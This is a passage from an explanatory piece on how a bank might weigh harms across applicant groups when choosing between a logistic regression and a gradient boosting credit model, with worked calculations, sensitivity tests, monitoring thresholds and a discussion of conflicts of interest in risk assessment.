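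The logistic regression's reasons come directly from its weights. For the gradient boosting model, the bank can change the inputs named in a letter, run the model again and confirm that the decision changes. Both remaining designs therefore pass, though a correct reason may still be hard for an applicant to use.

### The calculation

For each group, the bank multiplies the number of people exposed to each harm by its probability and severity, then adds up the results:

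risk to group g = Σ (people in g exposed to harm h × probability of h × severity of h)

Suppose the bank expects 10,000 applicants a year and will grant 7,500 loans with either design. Rounding Alcarva's share gives 2,300 applicants in Group A and 7,700 others. The assumed default rates are 20% and 14%, which together come close to the study's overall rate. The training data contain 20,000 past borrowers, with the same share in Group A as in the study. The other inputs are:

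| Input | Reweighted logistic regression | Debiased gradient boosting | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection ratio | 0.85 | 0.84 | Study |
| Extra wrongful refusals in Group A | 8.6 points | 10.4 points | Study |
| Creditworthy applicants outside Group A wrongly refused | 18.5% | 17.0% | Assumption |
| Refused applicants who can't use their letter: Group A | 10% | 30% | Assumption |
| Refused applicants who can't use their letter: others | 10% | 20% | Assumption |
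| Past borrowers exposed in a year | 0.1% | 0.3% | Assumption |

The assumed refusal rates of 18.5% and 17.0% produce error counts that roughly fit the published AUCs, provided the scores follow bell-shaped curves. The higher figure for Group A's letters under gradient boosting reflects the earlier finding that post-hoc explanations can fit small groups less well, but the bank would have to measure the actual figure.

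Group A's results under logistic regression show how the numbers fit together:

1. Of the 2,300 applicants, 1,840 would repay. The bank wrongly refuses 18.5% + 8.6% = 27.1% of them, or 499 people, and lends to the other 1,341.
2. With 7,500 loans in total and a selection ratio of 0.85, Group A receives 1,519 loans.
3. The difference, 1,519 − 1,341 = 178, is the number of loans to people who will default.
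4. The bank refuses the remaining 781 applicants in Group A. About 10% of them, or roughly 80 people, can't use their letters.

The severities are assumptions too. A wrongful refusal counts as 1, an unaffordable loan as 2, a letter the applicant can't use as 0.5 and an exposed financial history as 1. The table gives the expected number of people harmed and the weighted totals, with the number of unusable letters rounded to the nearest ten.

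| Harm (assumed severity) | Logistic regression: Group A | Logistic regression: others | Gradient boosting: Group A | Gradient boosting: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusal (1) | 499 | 1,225 | 504 | 1,126 |
| Unaffordable loan (2) | 178 | 584 | 168 | 500 |
| Refusal that can't be contested (0.5) | 80 | 170 | 240 | 340 |
| Data exposure (1) | 5 | 15 | 14 | 46 |
| Weighted total | 900 | 2,493 | 974 | 2,342 |

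The total across the groups is 3,393 for logistic regression and 3,316 for gradient boosting, so gradient boosting is about 2% better. It makes 94 fewer wrongful refusals and 94 fewer unaffordable loans. But nearly all of this benefit goes to applicants outside Group A. Wrongful refusals fall by 99 among those applicants and rise by 5 in Group A, an increase small enough to be chance. Applicants in Group A also get 10 fewer unaffordable loans and 160 more letters they can't use.

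### Changing the weights

To test how much the result depends on the severities, the bank changes one at a time:

| Severities | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Lower total | Lower for Group A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3,393 | 3,316 | Gradient boosting | Logistic regression |
| Refusal that can't be contested: 1 instead of 0.5 | 3,518 | 3,606 | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
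| Unaffordable loan: 1 instead of 2 | 2,631 | 2,648 | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| Unaffordable loan: 4 instead of 2 | 4,917 | 4,652 | Gradient boosting | Logistic regression |
| Data exposure: 5 instead of 1 | 3,473 | 3,556 | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |

Doubling the weight on refusals that can't be contested reverses the choice. The two designs tie when that weight is about 0.73 and the others are unchanged. The overall ranking is therefore sensitive to the weights, but the result for Group A is much less so. With the other weights unchanged, gradient boosting becomes better for Group A only if an unaffordable loan counts more than nine times as much as a wrongful refusal.

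That result depends on the assumption about letters. If only 10% of applicants in each group could not use their letters under either design, the two designs would be nearly equal for Group A, and gradient boosting would be clearly better overall.

### The decision record

The bank could defend either design. Suppose it chooses the reweighted logistic regression, because Group A already bears more harm per person and the alternative's 2% advantage is based on guesses. It should record the choice and the reasons for it, along with the rejected designs, all the assumptions and the weights that would have led to a different choice.

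The bank also has to decide how to monitor the model. Chhun and colleagues recommend tracking fairness by group after launch, with a confidence interval for every measure, and giving people a way to contest decisions. The bank can observe approval rates, defaults, complaints and appeals directly. To estimate wrongful refusals, it might lend to a small random sample of applicants it would otherwise have narrowly refused, though some of them will default, which will harm them as well as the bank.

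The record should also state when the bank will withdraw the model. With about 5,000 applications in six months, chance could move the measured selection ratio by about 0.04 in either direction. The bank might investigate whenever the six-month ratio falls below 0.8, and stop automatic refusals if the whole plausible range is below that level. Waiting for that much evidence protects the bank from false alarms but leaves applicants exposed to possible bias for longer. The bank also needs an upper limit, because correcting a bias can reverse it, as happened in Amsterdam. That limit could be 1.25, the ratio at which other applicants are approved at four fifths of Group A's rate. The bank could also withdraw the model if more than 1% of a random sample of letters give a reason that the model did not use.

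### Do the weights decide everything?

A critic could say that the arithmetic only restates a value judgement in numbers. Nothing in the data establishes that an unaffordable loan is twice as bad as a wrongful refusal, and someone who prefers gradient boosting can pick weights that favour it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds the same problem in tests of AI safety, whose severity scales lack a principled basis, and recommends that designers justify the scales explicitly instead of relying on ad hoc judgements.

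The criticism is correct, but the bank had to make this judgement anyway. Once only two designs are left, it can also ask people to choose between them without using weights, by describing outcomes that could happen to them. For example, it could ask past applicants, including those it refused, the hard question of whether they would accept 330 more letters that people can't use and 40 more exposed borrowers in return for 94 fewer wrongful refusals and 94 fewer unaffordable loans.

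The bank should report each group's answers separately, since claimants and non-claimants differed in the welfare surveys. It would still have to decide whose answers count for more. Participation may also reveal a harm that the bank left out. For example, a refused applicant might care most about how long an appeal takes, which none of the four rows covers.

### Who bears the harm?

Adding the groups together made gradient boosting look better, although it was worse for Group A. Any total can mislead in this way, because a benefit to a large group can outweigh a harm to a small one. Reporting each group separately shows the harm but doesn't determine what to do about it.

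The bank could give extra weight to harm suffered by the worse-off group. Under the original severities, gradient boosting increases Group A's total harm by 74 and reduces the others' by 151, so the choice reverses if the bank gives harm to Group A slightly more than twice the weight of harm to others. The bank could instead adopt a rule that no design may leave the worse-off group worse off than an available alternative would. That rule protects Group A, but it could require the bank to give up a large benefit for everyone else to spare the worse-off group a trivial loss. A third option is to add another minimum requirement, such as a limit on the gap in wrongful refusals.

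Comparing two groups is also not enough, as the concern about migrant women in Amsterdam suggests. In workshops with banks and insurers, the French supervisor's staff found that participants almost always compared groups defined by one trait, such as gender. The staff recommend looking at combinations of traits when there is enough data.

### Uncertain probabilities

The results are given to the nearest person, but several inputs are guesses. The bank knows quite well how many people it will refuse, but very little about the chance that an outsider will extract a borrower's history. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) discusses replacing single probabilities with ranges when knowledge is limited, and reporting the strength of the knowledge behind an assessment so that decision-makers can judge whether to act or gather more data.

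Expressing inputs as ranges can show which uncertainties affect the choice. In the original calculation, about 23% of all refused applicants can't use the letters from gradient boosting. Gradient boosting keeps its overall advantage as long as the true share is below 29%. If the bank believes only that the share is between 15% and 35%, it can't choose a design from the total alone.

The bank could measure this by giving realistic letters to past applicants and asking them to find a planted mistake in the file or work out what would change the decision. If 23 of 100 people failed, the plausible range for the failure rate would be about 15% to 32%, which still includes the tipping point. If 230 of 1,000 failed, the range would be about 21% to 26%, and gradient boosting would have the lower total at the original weights. No similar test would settle the chance of a data leak, because attackers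 may find methods that nobody has tried. The bank can only check how high that chance would have to be to change its decision.

### An assessor with an interest

The bank also has a financial interest in the answer. The average loan in Alcarva's data was €8,730. If the bank lost half of that on each default, 94 fewer bad loans would save it about €410,000 a year, not counting any profit from 94 more good ones. Its staff therefore have a reason to assume that applicants can use the letters from gradient boosting, or to give unusable letters a low weight.

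A scoring formula can make a risk assessment look more rigorous without making it possible to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a developer that rated hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying scores for factors such as likelihood and severity. The reviewers could not tell how the developer arrived at those scores, and gave it 0% for defining its method precisely.

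As with the choice of a fairness criterion, the best protection is to fix the weights, minimum requirements and tests in advance, and to have people outside the development team approve them. Chhun and colleagues want senior management to set the fairness policy, and independent validation and internal audit to check how developers apply it, but all of these people work for the bank. A regulator or an outside auditor with the full list of assumptions could redo the calculation and see which assumptions the result depends on. Publishing the tipping points would also help, because an assumed share of 28% would look suspicious beside a tipping point of 29%.

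### Compared with a list of principles

Both remaining designs could satisfy a typical list of AI principles. They give reasons for refusals, include a correction for bias, and predict default much better than chance. Bank staff could cite one principle to support the more accurate design and another to support the more understandable one.

The risk model narrows their disagreement. They can agree that gradient boosting helps mainly applicants outside Group A, that its overall advantage disappears if too many people can't use their letters, and that a test with 1,000 past applicants would largely settle whether that happens. Any disagreement that remains after the test is about how much a usable explanation is worth or how much priority Group A should have. The bank's board, its regulator and its applicants can discuss those questions without knowing how gradient boosting works.
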